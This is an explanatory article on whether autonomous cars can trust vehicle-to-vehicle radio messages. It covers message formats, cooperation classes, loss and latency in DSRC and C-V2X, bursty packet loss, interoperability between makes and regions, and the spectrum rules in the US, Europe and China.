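# Can autonomous cars rely on vehicle-to-vehicle messages to coordinate?

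## What cars tell each other and how far they might depend on it

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) is the direct exchange of short radio messages between vehicles. Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) also includes messages exchanged with traffic signals, roadside stations and devices that pedestrians carry. A car with V2V can broadcast its position and speed, share what its sensors detect, and arrange with nearby cars which goes first. US regulators originally wanted these messages to warn human drivers. An autonomous car could also use them to decide how to drive, and it would then matter a lot how often messages go wrong and what the car does when they do.

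Suppose an autonomous car is waiting at a rural junction to turn left across the oncoming lane. A truck opposite, also waiting to turn left, hides a car coming up beside it at 100 km/h. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) need a more or less clear line of sight, so the autonomous car can't detect the other car until it emerges from behind the truck. If it emerges 50 m from the junction, it will reach the junction 1.8 seconds later. A radio message received when the other car is 300 m away would give the autonomous car almost 11 seconds' warning.

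The 300 m figure comes from *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, proposed requiring V2V in all new light vehicles. NHTSA put the range at 300 m or more, nearly double the detection distance of some onboard systems of the time. It also valued the content of the messages, since a car can broadcast that its driver is braking or steering before any outside sensor could detect this from the car's motion. NHTSA gave left turns as its example of what V2V does well. *Safety Use Cases*, from the U.S. Department of Transportation, lists a Left Turn Assist for that situation and an Intersection Movement Assist for traffic hidden by an obstacle.

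NHTSA expected two such applications to prevent hundreds of thousands of crashes and more than a thousand deaths a year. But it withdrew the proposal because, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023), a newer radio protocol and new rules for the frequency band had made it outdated. Its estimate does not carry over directly to autonomous cars, because it concerned warnings that prompt a driver to look up and check, whereas the autonomous car at the junction has already looked and has only the message to go on.

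### The messages

Vehicle-to-vehicle messages come in four main types. The European names in the table come from the standards body ETSI. Its *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024) sets out how the types fit together.

| Message | What it carries | European name |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The sender's own position, speed, heading, size and type | Cooperative Awareness Message |
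| Hazard warning | An event, such as an accident, roadworks or a stationary vehicle | Decentralized Environmental Notification Message |
| Detected objects | Other road users that the sender's sensors have picked up | Collective Perception Message |
| Intended maneuver | A planned path, or a request or offer to coordinate | Maneuver Coordination Message |

The other message types build on the status message, whose American counterpart is the Basic Safety Message. Volkswagen already sells cars in Europe that send status messages, as Bauder and colleagues (2023) note in *Cooperative Awareness Messages*. Under the specification that ETSI issued in May 2026, a car broadcasts a new status message when its heading has changed by more than 4 degrees, its position by more than 4 m or its speed by more than 0.5 m/s since the last one. It sends at least one message a second and at most ten. At a steady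 100 km/h, a car covers 4 m in 144 milliseconds, which works out at five to seven messages a second. A stationary car sends one a second. Braking harder than 5 m/s² raises the rate to ten a second if the radio channel is free enough. A pause of several hundred milliseconds can therefore be normal, and a receiver cannot tell at once whether the sender had nothing new to report or a message was lost. Other cars do not relay status messages, so each one has to reach the receiver directly from its sender.

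A vehicle can use detected-object messages to report cars that have no radio. If the car behind the truck had no radio, the truck could report it, provided the truck had a rear-facing sensor. Combining such reports into one picture of the road is called collaborative perception. A maneuver message describes what the sender plans to do in the next few seconds, which no sensor can measure. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) points out that the message's effect still depends on the planning software in the car that receives it.

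### Degrees of cooperation

SAE International, an engineering standards organization, sorts cooperation into four classes in *J3216_202504 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). The phrases describing the classes below come from the 2021 edition, as the EU-funded project FAME reproduces them.

In Class A cooperation, called status-sharing, the sender reports where it is and what it perceives. In one example from FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), a roadside device at a crosswalk reports an approaching pedestrian, and a nearby car may use the report along with its own sensor data. A wrong report can give the car a false picture of its current surroundings, causing it to brake for a pedestrian who is not there or approach too fast because the device reported nobody.

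In Class B, intent-sharing, the sender tells other cars "What I plan to do." *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023), drawing on the SAE text, explains that the sender carries out its plan however others respond, and that the receiver is free to disregard the message. ETSI compares intent-sharing to a turn signal, which drivers sometimes forget or set by mistake. Suppose the car behind the truck broadcasts that it will turn off before the junction, but then drives straight on. The position and speed it broadcast were correct throughout, but the waiting car relies on the stated plan and pulls out when there is no gap.

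In Class C, or agreement-seeking cooperation, cars exchange messages to agree on a joint maneuver. In the protocol of *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026), cars broadcast their planned paths at least once a second. To arrange a maneuver, one car sends a request, another responds, and a confirmation follows. During the maneuver, they exchange status updates every 100 milliseconds. Agreement can also be implicit. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner et al., 2023) describes protocols in which a car infers consent from changes in another car's planned path. Class C introduces the danger that one car will act on an agreement that the other never received or has since abandoned. The SAE definition allows for this. According to FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), a participant may depart from the plan, and every participant must drive competently whatever the others do. Applied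 strictly, this rules out any joint maneuver from which a car cannot safely withdraw.

Class D is prescriptive cooperation ("I will do as directed"). The directions may come from a road authority or a fleet operations center. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) explains that the receiver does not have to be willing, but there must be a prior understanding that it will comply. SAE's *J3256_202403 Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a highway merge directed by roadside equipment. In *CoSafe* (2026), a roadside unit monitors the planned paths of all autonomous cars in its area and sends a replacement path to any car it flags as unsafe. A false order could steer a car directly, so ETSI wants senders to have special permission and receiving cars to check orders before acting on them. That check fits awkwardly with SAE's definition of the class, which is based on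 compliance, and it is still unsettled how far a car may refuse.

The letters measure how much say the sender has, not how dangerous a wrong message would be. Close following illustrates the difference. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses onboard sensors to keep its distance from the car ahead. The cooperative form (CACC) also uses acceleration data that the car ahead sends by radio, so it can hold a shorter time gap, which is the distance to that car divided by the following car's own speed. Designers want a line of these cars to have string stability, meaning that one car's braking does not grow as it passes down the line. The cars share plain status data and don't have to negotiate or give orders, but a bad value can still leave the following car with very little time to react.

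### Four ways a message can fail

A message can be lost, late, misunderstood or false, and the remedies differ.

Engineers measure message loss by the packet reception rate, the share of sent messages that a given receiver decodes. A low rate is a problem even when the car has already detected the sender. It is worse at the junction, where the car has not detected the sender and, if every message is lost, cannot tell that the road isn't empty.

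Latency is the time from a measurement in the sending car to its use in the receiving car. At 100 km/h a car covers 2.8 m in 100 milliseconds and 14 m in half a second. The message includes the sender's speed and the time of measurement, so the receiver can correct for most of this by projecting the position forward. The projection is wrong if the sender's motion changes after the measurement. If the sender starts to brake at 8 m/s² just afterward, then half a second later the projected position is off by only 1 m, but the assumed speed is too high by 4 m/s, or 14 km/h. For a car following closely, the speed error is more dangerous than the position error.

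A misunderstood message arrives on time and is correct, but the receiver cannot read it or takes it to mean something else. The two cars may use different versions of a format, or different radio technologies, since the older Wi-Fi-based DSRC and the cellular-based C-V2X cannot exchange messages. If the sender gives the position of its front bumper and the receiver takes it for the center of the car, the receiver misplaces the car by half its length, with no error message. For this reason, NHTSA regarded a common language as vital to the scheme.

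A message is false when its content does not match what is happening on the road, and many false messages are unintentional. A satellite receiver among tall buildings can easily be wrong by several meters, and ETSI warns that a position error may put the sender in a different lane from the one where it plans its maneuver. At the junction, such an error could make a car on a collision course seem about to pass safely.

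Other false messages are attacks, and what an attacker can do depends on whether they have valid credentials. An outsider has a radio but no valid credentials. They can jam the channel, causing messages to be lost, or record genuine messages and replay them when they are stale. An insider has credentials that other cars accept, perhaps obtained by tampering with their own car or extracting its keys. Other cars treat the insider as an authenticated sender, meaning one whose messages carry a valid signature from a recognized certificate, whether or not the content is true. An insider with several certificates may be able to pose as several cars, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026) adds that one compromised component in a cooperative system can spread errors to many vehicles at once.

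A car with a broken satellite receiver looks much like an insider attacker to the cars receiving its messages, because both send well-formed, correctly signed messages with wrong content. Misbehavior detection tries to find them by checking whether the content of signed messages is plausible and agrees with other evidence. ETSI's specification for status messages lists a check of the received information as optional. Faults occur regardless of the traffic, and test drives can establish how common they are. But an attacker can choose the worst moment and learn how to get past the checks, so a low rate of false messages in testing is weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve.

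### Trusted for what?

Whether a car can trust V2V depends on what it would do with the message and what it would do without one. With its radio off, the same car at the junction would creep forward until its sensors could detect traffic beyond the truck, or wait for the truck to move. This takes a few seconds, and robotaxis without V2V have to do it. SAE notes that nothing in its taxonomy implies that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

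A car can use messages only to add caution, waiting if it receives word of an approaching vehicle and otherwise driving as it would with the radio off. A lost message then leaves it no worse off than if the radio were off. A false message causes a needless wait, though on a fast road it could cause hard braking in front of other traffic, which is a real danger. If the car instead uses messages to remove caution, such as by turning without creeping forward because it has received no word of anyone coming, every failure in the list can lead to a collision. So can the presence of a car without V2V. If only three cars in ten have V2V, the car cannot tell from a lack of messages whether any of the other seven are approaching.

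Much of the benefit of vehicle-to-vehicle messages comes from letting cars drive less cautiously, for example by keeping a shorter time gap or merging more quickly, and it would be lost if messages were only allowed to add caution. ETSI observes that road users who cannot predict each other drive more slowly and wait for larger gaps, and that better knowledge of others' intentions would recover some of the lost traffic flow. However, messages are most useful where a car's onboard sensors cannot see, so those sensors cannot confirm them there.

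Let *b* be the harm a car avoids each time it acts on a good message, *h* the average harm it suffers each time it acts on a bad one, and *p* the share of messages acted on that are bad. Relying on messages makes the car safer than the radio-off car only if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *ph*. If a bad message does a thousand times as much harm as a good one prevents, then fewer than about one in a thousand may be bad. Better radio and better checks lower *p*, and a good fallback, the behavior the car adopts when it can no longer rely on messages, lowers *h*. Engineers can measure *p* for accidental failures, but an insider can partly choose it, so limiting *h* is the safer course against an insider.

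## How wireless messages are lost or delayed

In the junction example, the car hidden behind the truck broadcasts status messages, and the car waiting to turn needs to receive one. For each message, the hidden car measures its position and speed, signs the data, and transmits it when its radio gets a turn on the channel. The waiting car's radio decodes the signal, its computer verifies the signature, and its planning software uses the data. Each step takes time, and some messages never arrive because all the cars in the area share the channel.

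### Where the time goes

The wait for a turn to transmit can be longer than all the other radio steps combined. A DSRC radio sends almost immediately if the channel is free, whereas a C-V2X radio reserves an upcoming slot. Fouda, Berry and Vukovic (2023), in *Study of BSM Inter-Packet Gap Tails in C-V2X Networks*, explain that a car sending ten messages a second may pick a slot up to 90 ms ahead. Since it picks at random, the average wait is a little under 50 ms. The transmission itself takes 1 ms, and the signal travels 300 m in 0.001 ms.

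Tests with few radios and a clear channel give short delays. The Dresden test bed in *VALISENS* (2025) delivered messages in 3 ms on average and 5 ms at most. *Measurement-Based Performance Evaluation of SmartRSUs with Heterogeneous Antenna Architectures for V2X Communications* (2026) reports 1 to 4 ms between a parked car and a roadside unit beside it, depending on how many bits the radio encoded in each symbol. *CooperScene* (2026) reports a longer delay of 31 ms when three cars and a roadside unit exchanged lidar data over C-V2X.

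| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Measure | Up to 100 ms, if the car updates its position ten times a second |
| Sign and verify | Varies with the security hardware |
| Wait for a turn | Close to zero for DSRC on an empty channel; up to 90 ms for C-V2X |
| Transmit and decode | 1 to 5 ms in the short-delay tests |
| Use | Up to 100 ms, if the planning software runs ten times a second |

In the worst case, a C-V2X message is almost 300 ms old when the waiting car acts on it, not counting the security steps. The hidden car travels 8 m in that time. The trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International gives 100 ms as the limit for an intersection collision warning, but such limits cover only part of the total delay. *A Tutorial on 5G NR V2X Communications* (2021) defines them as running from when the sender's software generates the message to when the receiver's software gets it, so they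 exclude the age of the measurement and the wait for the planning software.

The receiver can correct for much of this delay, but not for a lost message. At ten messages a second, each lost message makes the receiver's latest information another 100 ms older.

### Why nobody acknowledges a broadcast

Cars do not acknowledge the status messages they receive, so a sender cannot tell when one is lost and needs resending, as a laptop can on home Wi-Fi when the router doesn't acknowledge its data. *Performance Analysis and Improvement on DSRC Application for V2V Communication* (2021) explains that collecting replies from every receiver would take up far too much of the channel. If 100 cars are in range of each other and each sends ten messages a second, full acknowledgment would require 99,000 replies a second. The sender also doesn't know which cars are in range, so it could not tell whose reply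 was missing. Resending is also less necessary because a message with a newer position is usually due within a fraction of a second.

The drawback is that the sender cannot detect when a message fails to arrive. The hidden car could broadcast twenty messages without any reaching the waiting car, and neither car would detect the failure.

### Hidden senders in DSRC

DSRC works much like Wi-Fi. According to *Analytical Models of the Performance of IEEE 802.11p Vehicle to Vehicle Communications* (2021), a car with a message ready first checks whether the channel is busy. If the channel is idle, the car transmits. Otherwise it waits until the channel is free, then waits a further random time so that several waiting cars do not all start at once. Two cars can still start together, and a receiver may then decode neither message.

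Checking the channel does not prevent collisions when two senders are out of range of each other. Suppose car B is driving between cars A and C, which are too far apart to detect each other's signals. A and C both find the channel idle and transmit, and their messages collide at B. Engineers call this the hidden-terminal problem.

*Measurement-based Modeling of Packet Inter-Reception Time in Presence of Radio Channel Congestion*, by Librino, Renda and Santi, reports signs on Italian highways that messages are lost when a distant vehicle fails to detect them and transmits at the same time. Three cars drove in a line, each sending ten status messages a second. A vehicle at each end of the line transmitted extra data to imitate the radio traffic of many more cars. The middle car received the outer cars' messages more reliably than they received its messages. The likely reason is that each outer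 car drove close to one of the interfering vehicles, which detected its signal and waited, while the middle car was farther from both, so they sometimes transmitted over its messages. The last car even received the front car's messages slightly more reliably than the middle car's, although the front car was farther away and the middle car often blocked the line of sight between them.

### Repeated collisions in C-V2X

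C-V2X divides time into slots of 1 ms and the radio band into subchannels. A car that sends ten messages a second reserves the same slot and subchannels in every 100 ms cycle. Fouda and colleagues describe how it chooses them:

1. It monitors the channel for a second and rules out places that other cars have reserved, unless their signals are weak.
2. If less than a fifth of the places remain, it also allows places with somewhat stronger signals, and repeats this until a fifth are available.
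3. It picks at random from the quietest fifth.
4. It keeps its choice for 5 to 15 messages. After that it either chooses again or keeps the same place for another run, with a probability that can be as high as 80%.

Reservations let cars avoid each other's transmissions in a way that DSRC does not. But *Improving One-Shot Transmission in NR Sidelink Resource Allocation for V2X Communication* (2023) points out that two cars can pick the same place if they choose at almost the same moment, before either has received the other's reservation. Their messages then collide in every cycle until one car picks another place. At the 80% setting, with runs of about a second, this takes two to three seconds on average. In more than one case in ten, it takes over five seconds, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel 140 m.

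The two cars cannot detect the problem by listening, because a radio cannot receive while it is transmitting. For the same reason, two cars that transmit in the same 1 ms slot on different subchannels cannot receive each other's messages, even if every other car receives both. If the hidden car and the waiting car shared a slot in this way, the waiting car would not receive the messages it needed from the hidden car.

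SAE's remedy is the one-shot transmission. Every few messages, a car sends one message in a newly chosen slot and then returns to its reserved one, which gives colliding cars a chance to get a message through. In simulations, *Interleaved One-shot Semi-Persistent Scheduling for BSM Transmissions in C-V2X Networks* (2021) found that this reduced the share of very long gaps by 95% to 99.6% at a distance of 200 m. Fouda and colleagues, also in simulation, found that one-shot transmissions slightly lowered the average packet reception rate and helped less in dense traffic. The conflict also remains, because both cars return to the slot they share.

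### Crowded channels

In theory, a 20 MHz C-V2X channel is full when about 250 devices are within range of each other, according to U.S. DOT's *Test Plan and Test Procedures Summary* (2021). Ten lanes of traffic with a car every 25 m would put 240 cars within 300 m of a given point.

Cars can lose contact with each other well before the radio channel is full. Librino and colleagues counted a blackout whenever a car received nothing from a given sender for more than a second. When they raised the share of time their DSRC channel was busy from 18% to 29%, blackouts became three to four times as frequent. ETSI recommends keeping the channel busy no more than 25% of the time, which is between those two levels.

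Congestion control reduces the load by making cars send messages less often. In the SAE rule that Fouda and colleagues simulated, each car counts the vehicles within 100 m whose messages it has received in the last second, and smooths the count over time. If the smoothed count *N* is below 25, the car sends a message every 100 ms. Above that, the interval in milliseconds is 100 × *N*/25, capped at 600 ms when *N* reaches 150. For example, the interval is 300 ms when *N* is 75.

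When cars send less often, fewer messages collide, but each lost message leaves a longer gap. At an interval of 600 ms, a single loss leaves a gap of 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 33 m. This hardly matters in a traffic jam, where no car is going that fast. However, the formula is based on the number of neighbors, not on speed, so a car doing 100 km/h in a free lane beside the jam would also send less often, unless a separate rule for sudden maneuvers overrode the formula.

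Cars can also reduce the load by transmitting with less power, which shortens their range, or by packing more bits into each symbol, which shortens the transmission but makes it harder to decode from far away. Either change would make the waiting car less likely to receive the hidden car's messages at 300 m.

### Reception in road tests

In Dresden, the *VALISENS* radios reached more than 1 km with a clear line of sight. Obstacles and distance weaken the signal, but how much varies widely from test to test.

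*Preliminary Comparison of Empirical Performance Between DSRC and CV2X for Emergency Response* (Raro, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) tested both technologies on roads at a university in the Philippines. A car sent messages to a roadside unit on a 3 m pole, and the researchers measured the share that arrived within 100 ms.

| Surroundings | Radio | 50 m | 200 m | 350 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear view | DSRC | 99.93% | 99.97% | 99.87% |
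| Highway, clear view | C-V2X | 89.67% | 49.33% | 39% |
| Highway, vehicle in the way | DSRC | 99.60% | 99.93% | 65.80% |
| Highway, vehicle in the way | C-V2X | 87% | 41% | 40% |
| Urban, clear view | DSRC | 96.07% | 95.40% | 34.53% |
| Urban, clear view | C-V2X | 95% | 59% | 44% |

For DSRC, a vehicle in the way made almost no difference at 200 m but caused a third of the messages to be lost at 350 m. At that distance, more messages were lost on the urban street, even with a clear view. Losses could be higher still at the junction. The blocking vehicle in this test was taller than the car's antenna but lower than the antenna on the pole, whereas a truck between two cars is taller than both antennas.

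The low C-V2X figures are hard to explain, but they probably reflect this equipment and its settings more than the technology. Only two radios were operating, so other cars' messages cannot have caused the losses. C-V2X can wait most of the allowed 100 ms for its slot, so counting late messages as lost may have lowered its figures, but this would not make reception fall with distance. Raro and colleagues suspect that the radios sometimes lost the satellite signal they need to transmit. The C-V2X radios also sent only 100 messages per run, against 1,000 for DSRC. Earlier studies that Raro and colleagues review found C-V2X more robust than DSRC at long range, and NHTSA (2024) reported to Congress that the two performed similarly on closed courses with few cars and nothing blocking the signal.

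Wu and colleagues, whose C-V2X radios had a 31 ms delay, also lost 38% of packets, even after cutting their lidar data to fit the channel's capacity. Lidar data loads the channel far more heavily than status messages do, so this figure does not directly apply to them. It does show that packets can be lost even when the channel has enough capacity to carry them.

Jang, Jang and An of the Korea Electronics Technology Institute ran the test closest to the case of the truck at the junction. They used the newer, 5G-based form of C-V2X and completely blocked the view between two cars, in some runs with a large truck. Communication stayed reasonably reliable. Radio waves can reflect off surfaces and bend around edges, so a truck that hides a car from a camera does not necessarily block the car's messages.

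Raro and colleagues sent 3,000 DSRC messages at each distance, too few to establish very high reliability. The 5G tutorial lists reliability requirements of up to 99.999% for advanced automated driving. A test would need to send about 300,000 messages in a row without a loss to show with 95% confidence that no more than one in 100,000 fails. At ten messages a second, that would take more than eight hours.

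Engineers therefore rely on simulation for heavy traffic, and its accuracy varies. *VaN3Twin* (2025) found that an existing simulator's reception rate differed from the measured rate by 12.8%, even in open, flat countryside without buildings or trees. Yılmaz (2025), in *Simulated versus Field Test LTE V2X Per Performance in Congested Highway Vehicular*, compared a simulator with U.S. Department of Transportation field tests of congested C-V2X channels. Their results agreed when devices sent messages every 600 ms or used congestion control. At a fixed interval of 100 ms, when the channel was busiest, some simulated results fell outside the error bars of the field tests.

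### Jamming

A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out other signals in the band, and digital signatures do not protect against it. It can also keep cars that use DSRC from sending at all, because they detect a busy channel and wait.

C-V2X also depends on satellite signals to keep its slots aligned, so interference with those signals could silence C-V2X radios even when there is no interference in the V2X band. U.S. DOT's *LTE-V2X Analysis* lists loss of GPS, blocked signals and dense traffic among the difficult conditions in its test program.

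The waiting car's radio can often distinguish jamming from an empty road, because a jammed channel carries a lot of radio energy but few readable messages. A heavily congested channel can look similar, but in either case the lack of readable messages is not good evidence that the road is empty.

### Why the length of gaps matters more than the average

In C-V2X, collisions between transmissions repeat, and a truck that blocks one message is likely to block the next, so a car can miss several messages in a row. An average packet reception rate of 90% would be adequate for a car that gets ten messages a second if each message had an independent 10% chance of failing, but it may not be when losses are consecutive.

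Edgar Gilbert's *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel* (1960) models a channel whose errors come in bursts, a pattern that independent trials fail to reproduce. The channel switches between a good state and a bad one. In the simplest version, every message arrives in the good state and none in the bad state. If *p* is the chance of switching from good to bad before the next message, and *r* is the chance of switching back, bursts of loss last 1/*r* messages on average and the long-run share of lost messages is *p*/(*p* + *r*). A later version, the Gilbert-Elliott model, allows some losses in the good state and some successes in the bad one. A teaching example in LNTwww's *Burst Error Channels* uses error rates of 1% in the good state and 40% in the bad one.

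If a car sends ten messages a second and another car receives 90% of them, with each loss independent of the others, a run of three or more losses begins about every 111 seconds on average. Such a run begins when one message arrives and the next three fail, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009, or about once in 1,111 messages.

If losses instead come in bursts averaging five messages, then *r* = 0.2, and an overall loss of 10% requires *p* to be about 0.022. A burst then begins once in 50 messages, since 0.9 × 0.022 = 0.02, and lasts for at least three messages with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Bursts of three or more losses therefore begin with probability 0.02 × 0.64 = 0.0128 per message, which is once in 78 messages, or about every 8 seconds. The difference between bursty and independent losses is much larger for longer runs.

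| Losses in a row | Independent losses | Bursts averaging five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Every 111 seconds | Every 8 seconds |
| 5 or more | Every 3 hours | Every 12 seconds |
| 10 or more | Every 35 years | Every 37 seconds |

Road data suggest that wireless messages are lost in bursts. *A Measurement-based Study of Beaconing Performance in IEEE 802.11p Vehicular Networks* (Martelli, Resta and Santi, 2012) found that the Gilbert-Elliott model of bursty losses closely matched the reception of DSRC messages on real roads. Blackouts tended to come in batches even when the average reception rate was fairly high, and that average was only loosely related to the length of gaps. Librino and colleagues found that assuming blackouts were independent always underestimated how often they occurred. At a channel load of 24%, a model fitted to their data predicted a blackout of more than a second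 between the first and last cars about every five seconds.

Some safety calculations still assume that losses are independent. *Toward Safe and Energy-Efficient 5G NR V2X Communications in Rural Environments* (2025) does so to keep the mathematics manageable. It uses a car's speed, the sending rate and the average reception rate to estimate how far the car travels before a message arrives. Its formula would give the same distance for both links in the table. A more useful measure for safety is the chance that two cars receive nothing from each other during a given period, which *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) calls the wireless blind spot probability.

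How long a gap a car can tolerate depends on what it is doing. A car following another closely needs a steady stream of updates, but the waiting car at the junction needs only one message to learn that the hidden car exists. At 100 km/h and ten messages a second, the hidden car sends about 108 messages while approaching from 300 m away. Losses that come in bursts averaging five messages would almost never include all of them. The danger at the junction is that the truck stays where it is, so a bad state can last for the whole approach.

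Relaying messages through other cars can get around an obstacle of this kind. In the Italian tests, each car's messages also included the latest data it had received from the others, which made blackouts between the first and last cars about ten times less likely. However, each message had room for data from only three cars, and a receiver that uses relayed data has to trust the relaying car as well as the original sender.

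### What acknowledgments add in newer C-V2X

The older C-V2X standard, LTE-V2X, supports only broadcasts. A car can send each message twice, but it doesn't know whether anyone needs the second copy. If losses were independent, sending twice would cut a 10% loss rate to 1%, but a burst of losses can take out both copies. *Scalable Cellular V2X Solutions* (2023) warns that repeating messages drastically raises the channel load, especially on congested roads, where reception is already poor.

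The 5G-based version adds messages addressed to one car or to a group, and their receivers can reply. A receiver that decodes the message sends an acknowledgment, and one that detects the message but cannot decode it sends a negative acknowledgment. The sender repeats the message if it gets a negative acknowledgment or no reply. Repeating only those messages uses the channel more efficiently than sending everything twice.

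Group messages can also use a method that takes less channel time, described in *Evaluation of NR-Sidelink for Cooperative Industrial AGVs* (2023), a study of factory vehicles. Only receivers within a set radius reply, and only if they fail to decode the message. However, a vehicle that misses the transmission entirely sends no reply, so the sender treats the message as delivered.

Each acknowledgment or repeated message occupies the channel and adds delay. In a group, a single car with poor reception can make the sender repeat a message that all the others already have. Status messages are still broadcast without acknowledgments, so the hidden car cannot find out whether the waiting car has received one. Acknowledgments are more useful when two cars are arranging a maneuver, but they confirm only that the other car's radio decoded the message. Its planning software may still reject the request.

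## Whether cars of different makes can understand each other

For one car to act on another's message, both need the same kind of radio, the same message format and the same meaning for each field. If the message needs a reply, they also need the same rules for responding. Engineers call this interoperability, and the truck junction shows how vehicles can fail to meet each requirement.

Suppose the hidden car has a DSRC radio and the waiting car has C-V2X. The waiting car's radio detects energy on the channel but can't decode the message, so its planning software has no more information than if the hidden car had no radio.

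Even if both cars use C-V2X, they can fail to communicate if the hidden car sends the European status message and the waiting car's software supports only the American one. The waiting car's radio decodes the whole message, but the software discards it as an unsupported type. A software update could fix this, whereas a mismatch between radios usually requires new hardware.

A difference in meaning is harder to detect, because the software does not discard the message. The American message gives speed in steps of 0.02 m/s and the European one in steps of 0.01 m/s. An American car at 100 km/h therefore sends the number 1,389. If a faulty converter copies that number into a European message, the waiting car reads it as 50 km/h and calculates that it has twice as long to turn as it does.

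Cars that negotiate need shared rules for responding to requests. Suppose the waiting car sends a request to go first, and its maker's software treats half a second without a reply as consent. The hidden car's software ignores the request because its maker does not support requests of that kind. Both cars have read every field correctly, but the waiting car pulls out in front of a car that never agreed to slow down.

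### How the US changed radios

In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates most radio use in the US, reserved the 75 MHz of spectrum from 5.850 to 5.925 GHz for road messages. It intended the band for DSRC, but few automakers or road agencies used it.

NHTSA tried to change that in January 2017 by proposing to require DSRC in all new light vehicles. According to Out-Law News, the rule would have applied to 50% of new vehicles in its first year, 75% in the second and 100% in the third. If NHTSA had finished the rule in 2019, the 100% requirement would have taken effect in 2023. *DOT Releases Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Vehicle to Vehicle Communications*, from the law firm Wiley, gives the agency's cost estimate as roughly $135 to $300 per new vehicle. Automakers could have used a different radio only if it could exchange messages with DSRC radios, so C-V2X alone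 would not have qualified.

NHTSA received 492 comments on its proposed mandate. According to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2023), most of the organizations that commented supported the mandate, while most of the individuals were concerned about hacking, privacy or sensitivity to radio waves. NHTSA never issued a final rule.

In November 2020 the FCC gave the lower 45 MHz of the band to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices. It kept the upper 30 MHz for vehicles and required them to use C-V2X there. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) repeats its reasons. DSRC services had not materialized in 20 years, and other bands or technologies already provided, or could provide, many of the planned safety features. The state highway officials' association and ITS America, an association of road agencies and technology companies, went to court to recover the 45 MHz but lost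 in 2022.

The FCC adopted detailed C-V2X rules on November 20, 2024, and they took effect on February 11, 2025. New licenses since then have covered only C-V2X. Existing DSRC licensees can renew, but not beyond December 14, 2026, when all DSRC roadside units lose their authorization (FCC, 2024). The order is less strict about DSRC radios in cars. Utah's transportation department had told the FCC that it could not switch its car units off remotely and would replace them, and the FCC expects other operators to replace theirs or stop using them.

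The DSRC deadline still stood at the start of December 2026. *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)* (2026), another Wiley publication, lists the FCC's pending wireless deadlines and the agenda for its December 17 meeting, and neither includes a change to the DSRC date. The meeting also falls three days after the deadline. FCC staff can waive some deadlines without a meeting, as they did for a paperwork requirement in the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025), but few operators would need an extension. The same notice counts 124 active licensees, some already using C-V2X, and describes two decades of DSRC deployment as "extremely sparse."

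### Older and newer C-V2X

The US will still have more than one type of radio after DSRC ends, because C-V2X has two main generations that cannot decode each other's direct messages. 3GPP, the partnership that standardizes mobile networks, defined the LTE version in Release 14 of its specifications and the 5G version in Release 16. Autotalks, a maker of V2X chips, told the FCC that "Releases 14, 15, and 16 are non-interoperable" and asked it to name the releases that cars should use.

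The FCC declined to name a release in its rules. T-Mobile had warned that such rules would soon be out of date, and the Institute of Transportation Engineers expected Release 14 equipment to stay in use even after Release 16 became dominant. The FCC wrote that it expects the industry to make all equipment work together and future equipment compatible with old, but it did not require either.

One way to meet that expectation is to fit new cars with both LTE and 5G radios. They would keep sending status messages over LTE for as long as LTE-only cars remained on the road, and use 5G for anything more demanding. But a second channel for 5G would have only 10 MHz of spectrum, because the organizations that deployed C-V2X early, under FCC waivers, used the other 20 MHz as a single channel.

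Cars with different radios could also exchange messages through the mobile phone network and a server that translates between them. ITS America (2025) argues for using such cloud services alongside direct radio. They would suit a warning about roadworks 2 km ahead better than one about the hidden car at the junction, where a delay of even a tenth of a second matters. Cars of different makes may still be unable to exchange messages this way if their automakers' servers aren't connected to each other.

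### Europe and China

The European Union has left the choice of radio open since 2019, when its member states blocked a regulation that would have favored ITS-G5, the European form of DSRC. Volkswagen's cars use ITS-G5. The 5G Automotive Association (5GAA), an industry group that promotes C-V2X, has been demonstrating the 5G version of C-V2X. 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a trial in real Paris traffic that used this version to protect pedestrians and cyclists. If another automaker builds the 5G radio into its European production cars, they will not be able to exchange messages directly with Volkswagen's.

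In 2018, China reserved 5.905 to 5.925 GHz for the LTE version of C-V2X. Those frequencies lie within the American band, so a Chinese and an American car could in principle decode each other's signals. But they would still not understand each other's messages, because China has its own message standard and each region has its own certificate system.

Few cars drive from one of these regions to another, so the main effect of the differences between regions is the cost to automakers of developing and testing a version for each market. Incompatibility between cars in the same region is a safety problem, and Europe is the most exposed to it.

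### The same car in two message formats

The American and European status messages report much the same facts, but they differ in ways that a converter has to handle.

| | US Basic Safety Message | European Cooperative Awareness Message |
|---|---|---|
| Position given | Center of the vehicle | Middle of the front edge |
| Speed | Steps of 0.02 m/s | Steps of 0.01 m/s |
| Heading | Steps of 0.0125 degrees | Steps of 0.1 degrees |
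| Sending rate | Ten a second, fewer in dense traffic | One to ten a second, depending on movement |
| Hard braking | A flag in the same message | A separate hazard warning |

Confusing a vehicle's center with its front matters most for long vehicles. If software mistakes the center of a 12 m bus traveling at 100 km/h for its front, the bus arrives 0.2 seconds earlier than the software predicts.

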